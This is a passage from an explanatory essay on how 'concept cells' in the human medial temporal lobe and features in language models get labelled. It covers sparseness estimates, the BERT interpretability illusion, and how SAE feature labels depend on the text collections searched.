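The experimenter knows $s$ and wants $a$, so the formula has to be turned round. This requires a prior, an assumption about how likely each value of $a$ was before the experiment. Waydo and colleagues used a flat one, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Under a flat prior, every count of responses from 0 to $S$ is equally likely too, with probability $1/(S+1)$. Bayes' rule divides the first probability by the second:

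$$f(a\mid s)=(S+1)\binom{S}{s}\,a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}$$

Statisticians know this curve as the Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $S-s+1$. It peaks at $s/S$, and its mean is $(s+1)/(S+2)$.

For a cell that responded to one picture in 100, the curve peaks at 1%. The mean is 2/102, or about 2%, and there is a 95% chance that $a$ lies below 4.6%. If the patient knows 10,000 people and things, a cell with a sparseness of 2% would respond to 200 of them, and one with a sparseness of 4.6% to 460. A cell that responded to nothing in 100 pictures could have a sparseness of up to 2.9% by the same standard.

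More pictures would narrow the range, but slowly. An experimenter would need to show about 20,000 pictures to bring the mean down to one in 10,000 from a single response. At a hundred pictures per half hour, this would take 100 hours, and the wires can lose a cell's signal within a few hours.

The flat prior also has a large influence with so little data. It assigns a total probability of only 1% to values of $a$ below 1%, where most of the interesting possibilities lie. A prior that treats each order of magnitude as equally likely would halve the mean for the one-in-100 cell, from 2% to 1%. Half an hour of recording from one cell can therefore rule out a sparseness of 10% but can hardly distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

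Waydo and colleagues reduced the problem by pooling cells from the same session. If 40 cells are tested with the same pictures and most respond to none, the typical sparseness is probably much lower than any one of the 40 curves would suggest. Their version of the formula for a whole session uses the number of units that responded and the number of pictures that evoked a response. They applied it to 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. The average of the 34 session curves has a mean of 0.54%, with 95% of its weight below 1.4%.

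They contrast this with about 33% in a part of the monkey's visual cortex. That figure is a Treves-Rolls sparseness, which weak firing can inflate, so the real gap may be smaller. Their own estimate also depends on the response threshold. When they lowered it from five standard deviations to three, the mean rose to 1.2%.

Converting sparseness into a number of concepts per cell also requires knowing how many things the patient can recognise. Waydo and colleagues used an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 for a typical adult, which gives 50 to 150 things per cell. If the Aniston cell was typical, it would therefore have fired at dozens of other things that the experimenters did not show. Waydo and colleagues also put the number of cells in the MTL at about a billion, so some 5 million would respond to a typical picture.

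The size of the repertoire is the least well-supported number in this calculation. The estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 comes from research on how people recognise objects, and Magyar and Collins consider it far too low for everything a person remembers. An adult knows tens of thousands of words, and people can remember thousands of pictures they saw in one day. If the repertoire were a million concepts, a cell that responded to 0.54% of them would respond to 5,400. Waydo and colleagues consider the possibility that the repertoire is smaller. The cells might represent only things that the person has recently met or finds familiar, perhaps a few hundred at any time. Each cell would then respond to only one or a few of these, and a label for it would be nearly right for as long as the set stayed the same.

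### Familiar pictures and silent cells

*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how experimenters choose the pictures to suit each patient, including celebrities, landmarks, and the patient's own relatives and friends, because MTL cells respond more readily to things that matter to the person. One cell in the paper fired at Prince William and Kate Middleton four weeks before the royal wedding, and another at a cricketer two months after he had been the player of the series. Less familiar pictures would probably have produced fewer responses, so the estimate of 0.54% is likely to be too high for things in general.

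The sample of cells is also biased, because a wire can only detect a cell that fires. According to Waydo and colleagues, a bundle of four wires in the hippocampus has 120 to 140 cells within range, but researchers typically identify one to five units per electrode. Many of the rest may be silent because researchers haven't presented a stimulus they respond to. Leaving them out makes the average cell look less selective than it is.

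Better software recovers a few of these cells. On one wire, Rey and colleagues detected 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes. When they sorted the spikes by shape, about 1% came from a cell that responded selectively to the Taj Mahal. Before the sorting, busier cells nearby had completely hidden its response.

The estimate could also be too low, because some of the unresponsive units may have nothing to do with recognising things and so should not count. When Waydo and colleagues dropped half of the unresponsive units, the mean rose from 0.54% to 0.9%. They regard this effect as small and treat their result as an upper bound on the true sparseness. That seems reasonable, since the wires miss far more cells than they might wrongly include.

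### A few active cells and many almost silent ones

Waydo and colleagues assumed that all cells have the same sparseness, but their own check on the method gives reason to doubt this. With a sparseness of 0.54%, a typical session should have produced about 16 responsive units. The actual average was 7.9, about half as many, yet together those units responded to nearly as many pictures as predicted (16.4 versus 17.9).

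Magyar and Collins tested the assumption directly. They used counts from later recordings by Mormann and colleagues, who had shown patients an average of 97 pictures and reported how many units responded to none, to one, to two and so on. First they fitted a single sparseness to all 1,194 units from the hippocampus, and then they allowed two groups of cells, each with its own. The best single value was 0.26%. With two groups, about 6% of the units had a sparseness of 2.6%, and the other 94% had one of 0.1%. (The paper's abstract rounds these shares to 7% and 93%.) Putting the fitted values back into the binomial formula gives the number of units that each model predicts:

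| Pictures that evoked a response | Units recorded | Predicted, one group | Predicted, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0 | 18 |

The single-group model predicts twice the observed number of units that respond to exactly one picture, and almost none that respond to three or more. The two-group model fits well. A model with one active group and one that never responds fits worse, because it predicts too few units with exactly one response. In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin had already inferred two groups from the summary figures in the 2005 paper, and the later counts matched the pattern they predicted.

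Outside the hippocampus, the fit is good for the entorhinal cortex, the hippocampus's main source of input, but doubtful for the amygdala and poor for the parahippocampal cortex, where many cells respond to scenes. The two groups may also simplify a continuous range. Magyar and Collins say that the data cannot separate groups with similar sparseness, and they doubt that the groups are two anatomical types of cell. A cell that is almost silent for famous faces might be one of the active cells for tunes.

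Many recorded units are mixtures of cells, so Magyar and Collins repeated the fit assuming that about two thirds of the units contained two cells each. The almost silent group then grew to 96% of hippocampal cells, and its sparseness fell to 0.06%.

Under the two-group model, a unit that responded to exactly one picture has about an 87% chance of belonging to the almost silent group. Its expected sparseness is about 0.4%, a fifth of what the flat prior gave for the same observation. A unit that responded to two or more pictures almost certainly belongs to the active group, with a sparseness of about 2.6%. Active units make up 6% of the population but nearly 40% of the responsive units, so a study of only responsive units overrepresents them.

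Even the almost silent cells are unlikely to respond to only one thing each. If a person can recognize 10,000 to 30,000 things, a cell with a sparseness of 0.1% would respond to 10 to 30 of them.

### The dispute over grandmother cells

Most neuroscientists reject grandmother cells in favour of distributed coding, in which many cells together represent each thing and each cell helps to represent many things. The hippocampal counts seem to support distributed coding. If each cell responded to just one of 10,000 things, about 12 of the 1,194 units should have responded to at least one of the 97 pictures, but 175 did. The choice of familiar pictures would explain some of the excess, but familiarity would have to make a response about 15 times as likely to explain all of it.

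Magyar and Collins point out a gap in this argument. A picture of Jennifer Aniston may bring to mind the series *Friends*, her co-stars and an evening in front of the television, and each of these could have its own cells. The sparseness that an experimenter measures is then

$$a=\frac{(\text{concepts active at once})\times(\text{concepts per cell})}{\text{concepts stored}}$$

With a million stored concepts and a sparseness of 0.06%, the number of concepts per cell multiplied by the number active at once is 600. Each cell could represent 600 concepts with one active at a time, or ten concepts with 60 active. Counting responses to pictures can't distinguish between these possibilities. But Magyar and Collins think the sparseness is much too high for each cell to represent only one concept, because 600 concepts would then have to be active within a fraction of a second.

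In 2009 Jeffrey Bowers argued that models with a dedicated unit for each familiar word or object explain single-cell recordings better than distributed models do. Plaut and McClelland (2010) objected that he took too narrow a view of distributed codes. They added that the two kinds of code are hard to tell apart from activity alone, because a dedicated unit is often partly active for similar things. In a well-known model of reading, for example, the word "blur" strongly activates its own unit and weakly activates the unit for "blue". Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, replied that the two schemes lie on a continuum, and that it makes more sense to measure how sparse a code is than to classify it as one or the other.

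Plaut and McClelland's point also helps Bowers, because it means an extra response is not enough to rule out a grandmother cell. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers complains that his critics reject a version of the theory he does not hold. In his version, a person identifies a tulip when the activity of a tulip cell passes some threshold, and the cell is expected to respond more weakly to other flowers. He agrees that the brain has too few neurons to give every possible face its own cell. *Researchers keep rejecting grandmother cells*, by Bowers and colleagues, adds that much of the evidence against such cells comes from experiments with unfamiliar stimuli, for which the theory never predicted a dedicated cell.

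The complaint about unfamiliar stimuli is fair for experiments that showed monkeys the faces of strangers, but it doesn't apply to the MTL recordings, which used pictures of celebrities and relatives. The point about thresholds is harder to answer. Eight of the 51 invariant units reported in 2005 responded to two people or objects at five standard deviations above baseline, but Bowers could say that the brain's threshold is higher than the experimenter's. Unless someone finds out how strongly a cell must fire to signal "Jennifer Aniston" to other cells, almost any extra response can be reconciled with the theory, so it is difficult to test with recordings of this kind.

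Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Representation of Visual Objects by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, questioned the evidence for cells that respond to a single object because it came from sessions in which patients saw the same pictures several times. They recorded under more realistic viewing conditions. In the hippocampus, 28% of neurons encoded several objects and 18% encoded only one. In the amygdala, the shares were 30% and 19%. They concluded that a typical neuron in the medial temporal lobe encodes a considerable range of objects from different categories.

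Together, those shares mean that 46% of hippocampal neurons encoded something, compared with 15% of units in the counts that Magyar and Collins used. The difference probably comes partly from a more lenient test for a response. Such a test counts weak responses but also chance fluctuations, which would make a cell with one strong preference appear to have several. The result still weakens the case for calling the typical neuron a concept cell, because it shows how much that description depends on a strict threshold.

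The brain's record of a person also seems to depend on more than the selective cells. In *Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep* (2025), researchers trained a model to identify which concepts from a video patients were recalling, based on their neural activity. Of 626 units, 37 responded selectively to a single character. The model did no better on characters with more selective units, which suggests it also used other cells.

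### Graded responses

All these counts depend on the assumption that a cell either responds to a picture or doesn't. If its firing instead falls off gradually as pictures become less closely related to the one that excites it most, the number of things it responds to depends on the threshold the experimenter chooses. A standard set of a hundred pictures is badly suited to testing for gradual tuning. It might contain Jennifer Aniston, the Eiffel Tower and a spider, with almost nothing in between, so a gradually tuned cell would look all-or-none.

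Karkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, avoided this problem by choosing pictures during the recording. Their software analysed the spikes in real time, and when a picture evoked a response, it selected new pictures according to how close they were to the first in meaning. Concept cells responded more weakly the further a picture's meaning was from the cell's preferred concept. The researchers call this profile a semantic tuning curve. The curves differed in width between regions and were steepest in the hippocampus. Across the whole population of neurons, continuous measures of meaning predicted activity better than categories did.

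This is the most direct evidence so far on the question, because the experimenters tested stimuli that a fixed set would miss. It doesn't completely rule out all-or-none responses. A cell that either fires fully or stays silent would also produce a smooth average curve over many pictures if its chance of firing declined with distance in meaning from its favourite. Distinguishing this from a graded response would require looking at single presentations. The steep curves in the hippocampus also explain the earlier findings. With a steep curve and a strict threshold, only the favourite and its nearest neighbours count as evoking a response, and a set of a hundred pictures usually contains only the favourite.

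Which account is right makes little difference to the label. Under either one, the cell fires at things close in meaning to the one it is named after, and readers can't tell from the name how wide that range of things is.

### Faces that look alike

Two people can be similar in appearance as well as in meaning. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that some of the supposed concept cells respond to what a face looks like. They showed 12 patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each, and analysed 1,577 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus. By their criteria, 155 neurons were selective for identity, of which 53 responded to one celebrity and 102 to several.

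They then examined whether the celebrities that evoked a response in the same neuron resembled each other. They ran the photographs through an artificial network trained to recognise faces and used its activations to draw a map on which similar-looking faces lie close together. For each neuron, they marked the regions of the map where its responses were stronger than in randomly shuffled data. For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the celebrities that evoked a response fell in a single region. These faces shared features such as skin tone, eye shape and lip thickness.

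Visual similarity and conceptual association are hard to separate because people tend to see them together. When patients rated pairs of celebrities on both, the ratings correlated at 0.40. Cao and colleagues found neurons whose responses followed only visual similarity, only conceptual association, or both. They found the same mixture in an older, public set of recordings of identity neurons. Neurons tuned to visual similarity responded at 264 milliseconds, earlier than those tuned to conceptual association (387) or to a single celebrity (438). This order would make sense if the brain builds its representation of a person out of visual features. In 2025 and 2026, the group extended the approach from faces to other objects in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* and *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal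 lobe*.

The claim goes against the usual view of the region. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* (2020), Rey, Gori, Quian Quiroga and colleagues argued that MTL neurons tend to lack any representation of sensory features. They thought this lack would be useful for memory. Rey is now one of Cao's co-authors.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, reject the new interpretation. They object that Cao and colleagues showed each picture only once and used a weak threshold of two standard deviations, so many responses could be false positives. They find the regions on the map arbitrary and convoluted, with weak responses inside and strong ones outside. They also argue that a latency of 438 milliseconds is far too late for visual perception and points to memory. They add that conceptual relationships between the celebrities could still explain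 the tuning.

The objection about false positives is serious for individual neurons. Cao and colleagues first required a neuron's responses to differ between celebrities at the 5% significance level. If no neuron had any preference, about 79 of the 1,577 would pass that test by luck. Most of those would also pass the second requirement, a response to at least one celebrity two standard deviations above the neuron's average, because the chance that at least one of 50 random values is that high is roughly two in three. So up to half of the 155 identity neurons could be accidents. But 155 is still far more than chance would produce, so the population contains real identity neurons, even though nobody can be confident about any particular one.

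Each photograph was shown only once, but each celebrity appeared in ten different photographs. That gives ten trials per person, which is enough to average the neuron's responses to that person but not to establish how it responds to any one picture.

The argument about latency does not address Cao and colleagues' claim about visual features, which they base on neurons that respond at 264 milliseconds. The 438-millisecond latency is that of neurons that respond to one celebrity, and Cao and colleagues agree that those respond late.

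Unfamiliar faces can help separate the effect of looks from that of associations, because a patient knows nothing about a stranger. Cao and colleagues showed their patients 144 photographs of people they had never seen. For 26 neurons, some of these faces fell inside the region that the celebrity photographs had marked out, and the neurons fired more at those faces than at the others. This result is hard to explain by concepts alone, but the effect was small (0.18 standard deviations) and the sample was only 26 neurons. Some MTL neurons probably do respond to facial features, but the experiment does not show how many of the cells that pass the stricter 2005 criteria are among them.

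### What the name leaves out

Arruda and Quian Quiroga's own examples show that a concept cell can be hard to name even if visual features play no part. After the 2005 experiment, the Jennifer Aniston cell turned out to respond to Lisa Kudrow as well, who starred with her in *Friends*. It did not respond to the rest of the cast. "Jennifer Aniston" is therefore too narrow, and "the cast of *Friends*" is too broad. Another cell fired at Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both played opponents of Rocky Balboa, but not at Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. A third fired at aeroplanes and at Leslie Nielsen, an actor in the film *Airplane!*

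Arruda and Quian Quiroga think such cells encode associations from a person's own experience, which need not follow any category. If so, a correct label might require knowing the patient's history, and two researchers who saw only the pictures could both get it wrong. Magyar and Collins suggest a cell might stand for one memory, such as an episode of a show in which Aniston appears. All her pictures would evoke a response because they all bring back the episode, so a test using only pictures of her could not show whether the cell stands for Aniston or for the memory.

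A cell's response to a picture can also depend on what the patient is doing. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (2021), researchers recorded from 61 concept neurons while patients compared pictures. Thirty-three of these neurons responded, after a delay, to pictures other than their preferred one when the patient had to compare the two. They did not respond to the same pictures when no comparison was required, so researchers using a standard screening session would have taken the lack of response as evidence that the cells were selective.

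## The label depends on which texts were searched

A hundred pictures are a tiny sample of what a patient might recognise. Researchers labelling a feature in a language model can search millions of tokens for its strongest responses, but they read only the top of the list. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, a search of 10 million tokens will find 10,000 active ones. A reader who is shown the top 20 never sees the other 99.8%.

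A second meaning can be missing from the top 20 because it peaks slightly lower or because it is rare in the collection. Suppose a feature responds to recipes and to legal contracts, with 5,000 active tokens in each. Its activations in recipes follow a bell curve with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. In contracts the curve has the same shape, but the average is 5. The curves overlap so much that a random contract token beats a random recipe token 24% of the time. Let $Q(z)$ be the share of a bell curve that lies more than $z$ standard deviations above its average. The activation $t$ that a token needs to get into the top 20 then satisfies

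$$5{,}000\,Q(t-6)+5{,}000\,Q(t-5)=20$$

The solution is about 8.7. On average, 19.4 of the 20 tokens above it come from recipes and 0.6 from contracts, and slightly more than half the time the list contains no contracts at all. Extending the list to 200 tokens raises the contracts' share only from 3% to 7%. If the same feature is run on a collection with few recipes, the result is reversed:

| Collection | Active tokens in recipes | Active tokens in contracts | Recipes in top 20 | Contracts in top 20 |
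|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 5,000 | 5,000 | 19.4 | 0.6 |
| Few recipes | 50 | 5,000 | 2.3 | 17.7 |

One reader would write "recipes" and the other "legal contracts", although the feature is the same.

### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this effect in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers gave the model 624,712 sentences from four datasets: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other passages from Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the activations of the last layer's 768 neurons at a marker placed at the start, a common way to represent a whole sentence.

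The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the Quora questions asked what a song means, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described a character taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher who searched only one of these datasets would have had a clear label and no reason to doubt it.

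To find out how common this was, the team examined 25 random neurons and 33 random directions (arbitrary mixtures of neurons). Two annotators read each list of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the list contained top sentences or ten picked at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
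|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The random directions looked as meaningful as the neurons. Their patterns were as strong, covering an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences, compared with 6.8 for neurons. This matches the earlier finding with handwritten digits. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports apparently meaningful labels even for SAEs trained on models with random weights.

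Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. This figure is less certain than the others because the team had to judge which descriptions meant the same thing, and one list can contain several patterns. The published totals also add up to only one list per neuron, so it is unclear how many neurons the team compared across all four datasets.

### Why the lists looked meaningful

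Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. One is that each dataset covers a narrow range of English and occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset with high accuracy. The Quora sentences furthest along a direction are therefore in a different region from the Wikipedia sentences furthest along it, and the two sets may have nothing in common.

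This explains why the themes differ. The team attributes the existence of themes to local coherence, meaning that the sentences at one edge of a dataset are often neighbours, and neighbours tend to be alike. Local coherence is also the likely explanation for the digits. To test this idea, the team compared how close the top sentences were to one another with how close each was to its nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances matched better for lists with a pattern (a score of 0.026) than for lists without one (0.010). That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both scores are low on a scale that runs to 1, so the test only weakly supports the team's conclusion that the patterns arise mainly from local coherence.

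The last cause is annotator error. Some annotators reported about three times as many patterns per list as others. But error cannot be the main cause, because the same annotators agreed on a pattern in only 14% of the random lists.

A few unusual sentences also appeared in many lists. One Quora question about a word in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all the top-ten places. This may partly explain why neuron 221 seemed to respond to the meanings of songs. But removing even the most unusual 10% of sentences did not eliminate the illusion.

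The team leaves open the possibility that BERT's directions are meaningful, and distinguishes three ways a model might represent a concept such as mathematics. A global concept has a direction along which mathematical sentences become more common from any starting point. A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it works only in the region that one dataset occupies. A local concept has no direction of its own, but mathematical sentences sit together in a cluster, and a list of top-activating sentences may happen to be drawn from it.

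Word counts gave evidence for the first two kinds. For each neuron, the researchers sorted a dataset's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In a random order, this would happen 1.7% of the time. Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.6% showed it in the same direction in all four datasets. Given the single-dataset rates, only about 0.06% of pairs would agree across all four if the datasets were unrelated, so some global directions do seem to exist. They are much rarer than a study of one dataset would suggest, and the words most often involved were common ones such as "can", "is" and "they".

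The experiment covers one old model and one vector per sentence, mostly from the last layer. It tested neurons and random directions, not SAE features. Superposition would make a neuron likely to have several unrelated meanings, so the result does not show that an SAE feature's label would change as easily as a neuron's.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, suggest that searching real text may miss even more. They tested 924 BERT neurons on every word in the model's vocabulary. The best word for each neuron produced an activation of 1.3 on average. They also used activation maximization to compute artificial inputs that didn't have to match any word, and these averaged 42.5. The best words thus reached only about 3% of the activation that the artificial inputs produced. This gap matters less for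 labels than its size suggests, because BERT never receives such artificial inputs in normal use, and a longer text might activate the neurons more than a single word does.

### SAE features in different collections

The closest comparable experiment on SAE features is in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026). The paper used SAEs for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger, multilingual Apertus-8B. It searched four collections for each feature's top ten passages: the Pile (also the SAEs' training data), the web collection C4, Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. An explainer wrote a separate label from each collection, and a scorer tested each label on the same collection with four methods.

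If a score describes the feature, a feature that scores well on one collection should score well on the others. The researchers measured this with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance is between features, and the second is within a single feature across collections. An ICC of 1 would mean that every feature keeps the same score across collections. The results ranged from 0.02 to 0.41, and values below 0.5 conventionally count as poor. This instability wasn't visible in the averages. With one method, the average score for Pythia's features stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four collections, while the scores of individual features moved up and down.

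Some of that change in scores may be legitimate, as van der Ben and colleagues point out, because a feature for one kind of text should score differently on another. But this can't explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. By one method, the ten best-scoring features on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 less than expected by chance.

But the scores were also unstable when the collection stayed the same. When the researchers drew five different sets of ten passages from a feature's top 100, the ICC was between -0.08 and 0.35. For Pythia, the average of one kind of score over about 240 features ranged from -0.12 to 0.52 between draws. Chance differences in the passages should almost cancel out over so many features, so something else in the procedure probably varied too. The low agreement between collections therefore can't be attributed to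 the texts alone. The team also didn't report the more direct test of scoring a label written from one collection on another.

In the same experiment, of the 258 Pythia features that were active in at least one of the four collections, only 190 were active in all four. For Apertus, it was 189 of 264. More than a quarter of these features in each model would therefore get no label from at least one collection. Each collection had only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, and a larger search would find examples for some of the inactive features.

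A feature's label can depend on the language of the texts searched. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes 540 language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B, labelled from texts in 15 languages. A search of English text would find few good examples for most of them. Other features, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, respond across languages. A small forum study, *Low resourced languages get jailbroken more*, reports a feature whose activity predicted refusals in English but not in Japanese, though one feature is weak evidence.

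Labels also work best on text similar to the text they came from. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used features to search documents for properties such as hedging or a particular tone. They found features whose labels matched the query, then ranked documents by how strongly those features were active, so a bad label led to bad results. After they relabelled every feature using the Pile and a set of chatbot conversations, search results improved for documents that resembled those two collections. They wrote the labels from ten random activating phrases and ten non-activating ones rather than from the strongest activations, so sampling more widely within a collection does not remove the dependence on that collection.

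The same problem appears when researchers choose a feature by how well it separates two kinds of text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched the model Gemma 2 for features that indicate whether a question can be answered, using 2,000 examples from one dataset of passages and questions. The best features were right about 80% of the time on that dataset, but their results varied widely on others. Some, for instance, did well on equations with or without an unknown variable but badly on yes-or-no questions. In one of the two layers studied, better features existed for some of the other datasets, but the search on the first dataset had not found them. The label "unanswerable question" would have been too broad for the chosen features.

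### The texts used to train the SAE

The texts used to train the SAE also matter, because a concept that is rare in them may have no feature to label. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes a direct test of this from 2024. The researchers trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of a small chat model, using the Pile for one and chatbot conversations for the other. They then used the average difference in the model's activity between harmful and harmless requests to look for features related to refusal.

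In the chat-trained SAE, the two features that differed most between the requests were both active at the end of harmful ones. In the Pile-trained SAE, the top feature was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and the next was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. One chat-trained feature captured the refusal difference about as well as 32 features of the Pile-trained SAE combined. The researchers suggest that harmful requests are so rare in the Pile that the SAE trained on it did not learn a feature for them. It had a broader feature for mentions of harm. An auditor who searched its labels for "refusal" might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model did not represent refusal.

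The refusal test used one small model with one SAE per dataset, and SAEs differ even when trained on the same data. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them when trained identically except for their random starting weights. Random variation seems unlikely to explain the whole gap in the refusal test, because the difference went in the expected direction on several measures. The gap was much smaller in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), where an ordinary SAE for Gemma reconstructed the refusal direction with a similarity of 0.86 (1 is perfect) and further training on chat data raised this to 0.98.

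Mismatches of this kind occur in safety research too. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base GPT-4o model's activations on ordinary documents, then applied it to chat conversations with later versions of the model. According to *FaithfulSAE* (2025), an SAE trained on text that is foreign to the model may learn "fake features" that reflect quirks of the dataset rather than patterns in the model. The paper's remedy is to train the SAE on text the model generated.

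Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, offer a geometric account of the mismatch. For any set of texts, a model's activity is concentrated along certain main directions. Let $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ be the operation that keeps only the part of the activity along the main directions for some new texts, and $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ the same operation for the main directions of the SAE's decoder. The distance between the two is

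$$\Delta=\lVert\Pi_{\text{new}}-\Pi_{\text{dec}}\rVert_F$$

where the subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A change of language, for example, can rotate the model's main directions away from the SAE's, which makes $\Delta$ larger. Lim and colleagues prove that the activity lost as a result grows roughly with the square of $\Delta$. Their solution is to rotate the SAE's directions to fit the new texts while leaving the encoder alone.

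This makes the SAE's account of the model more faithful on the new texts, but it can't improve the labels. The encoder does not change, so every feature keeps the same activations and top examples and would get the same label. Each feature's direction has changed, however, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that its meaning and effect on the model may have changed too.

### Searching several collections

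Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. An alternative that takes less work is to search one varied collection. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) defends its labels on the grounds that it used the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and checked that each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. It also studied neurons that promote one particular next word, and the meaning of such neurons may be less likely to change between datasets. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest responses all came from one kind of text.

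The BERT results suggest that a top-ten list drawn from two combined datasets would often show sentences from only one of them. Across neurons and pairs of datasets, the activation ranges of the two top-ten lists overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62%, every sentence in one list activated the neuron more than every sentence in the other. Making a separate list for each dataset, as van der Ben and colleagues did, is better.

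If the top examples from different collections suggest different labels, the feature may have several meanings, or one broader meaning that no single collection reveals. For example, a feature that seems to be about recipes in one collection and laboratory protocols in another may respond to step-by-step instructions in general. Testing this broader label on both collections, including on other kinds of instructions, can show whether it holds. If it doesn't, each narrower label should state the kind of text it applies to.

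The time and money required depend mainly on how many features need checking. Van der Ben and colleagues needed 4,705 calls to a language model, which took just under five hours, for about 260 Pythia features and four collections. In the study of language-specific features, labelling 540 features cost about $5 and scoring the labels cost $45, or roughly nine cents per feature in total. At that price, labelling and scoring 100 features on four separate collections would cost about $37. Doing the same for the 34 million features of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE would cost about $12.6 million, or $1.3 million without the scoring.

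The choice of collections matters as much as the number. None of the four that van der Ben and colleagues used consists of chatbot conversations, so a label that was accurate on all four would still be untested on the text a deployed chatbot mostly processes.

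## Weak activations often do not fit the label

Texts that activate a feature less strongly often fit its label less well than the top-ranked texts, even when all of them come from the same collection. A researcher can measure how quickly the fit declines by sorting the feature's activations into bands by strength and calculating the precision of each band.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature below its peak

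Templeton and colleagues drew about 1,000 activations of Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature from the SAE's training data and asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade how well each text matched the label. Nearly all the strongest activations were on references to the bridge. Weaker ones were also on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments, and the grades fell as the activations weakened. The same happened with features for brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The transit feature, for example, activated weakly on assembly instructions explaining which through-holes to use for a part. The team chose all four features because they were easy to interpret, so labels for typical features may fit worse.

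The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* draws a harsher conclusion from the same graph. It argues that, by Opus's grades, the text at the feature's median activation is irrelevant to the bridge, and that the label fits only at very high activations, which it puts at under 10% of the total. It compares naming the feature after those activations to calling water "the drowning liquid". The 10% figure is a rough estimate made by eye from the graph. The claim about the median also comes from the graph but requires less precision, because it holds as long as more than half of the activations lie in the range where Opus usually gave the lowest grade.

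The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues checked against character codes also becomes less precise, falling from 98% precision at strong activations to 25% at the weakest. But only 0.13% of all tokens are Arabic, so a token that barely activates the feature is still about 190 times as likely to be Arabic as a random token. Weak activations can therefore be evidence for the label even when most of them don't fit it. Making the same comparison for the bridge feature would require knowing how often random text receives each grade.

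Some apparent misfits are errors in the test. Bricken and colleagues also studied a feature for DNA, using a program that recognised long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. The program missed sequences that contained spaces, punctuation or gaps, so it wrongly classed some real DNA as not fitting the label.

### Why weaker activations fit less well

Templeton and colleagues list several possible causes without choosing between them. One is that the activation's strength reflects the model's confidence that the concept is present, which is how Barlow interpreted firing rates in 1969. The feature would then activate weakly on passages that might be about the bridge, and most of those passages would be about something else. The Arabic figures are consistent with this explanation, but they would look much the same under the others. A better test would be to extend an ambiguous passage until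 its subject is clear, then check whether the activation rises if the subject is the bridge and disappears if it isn't.

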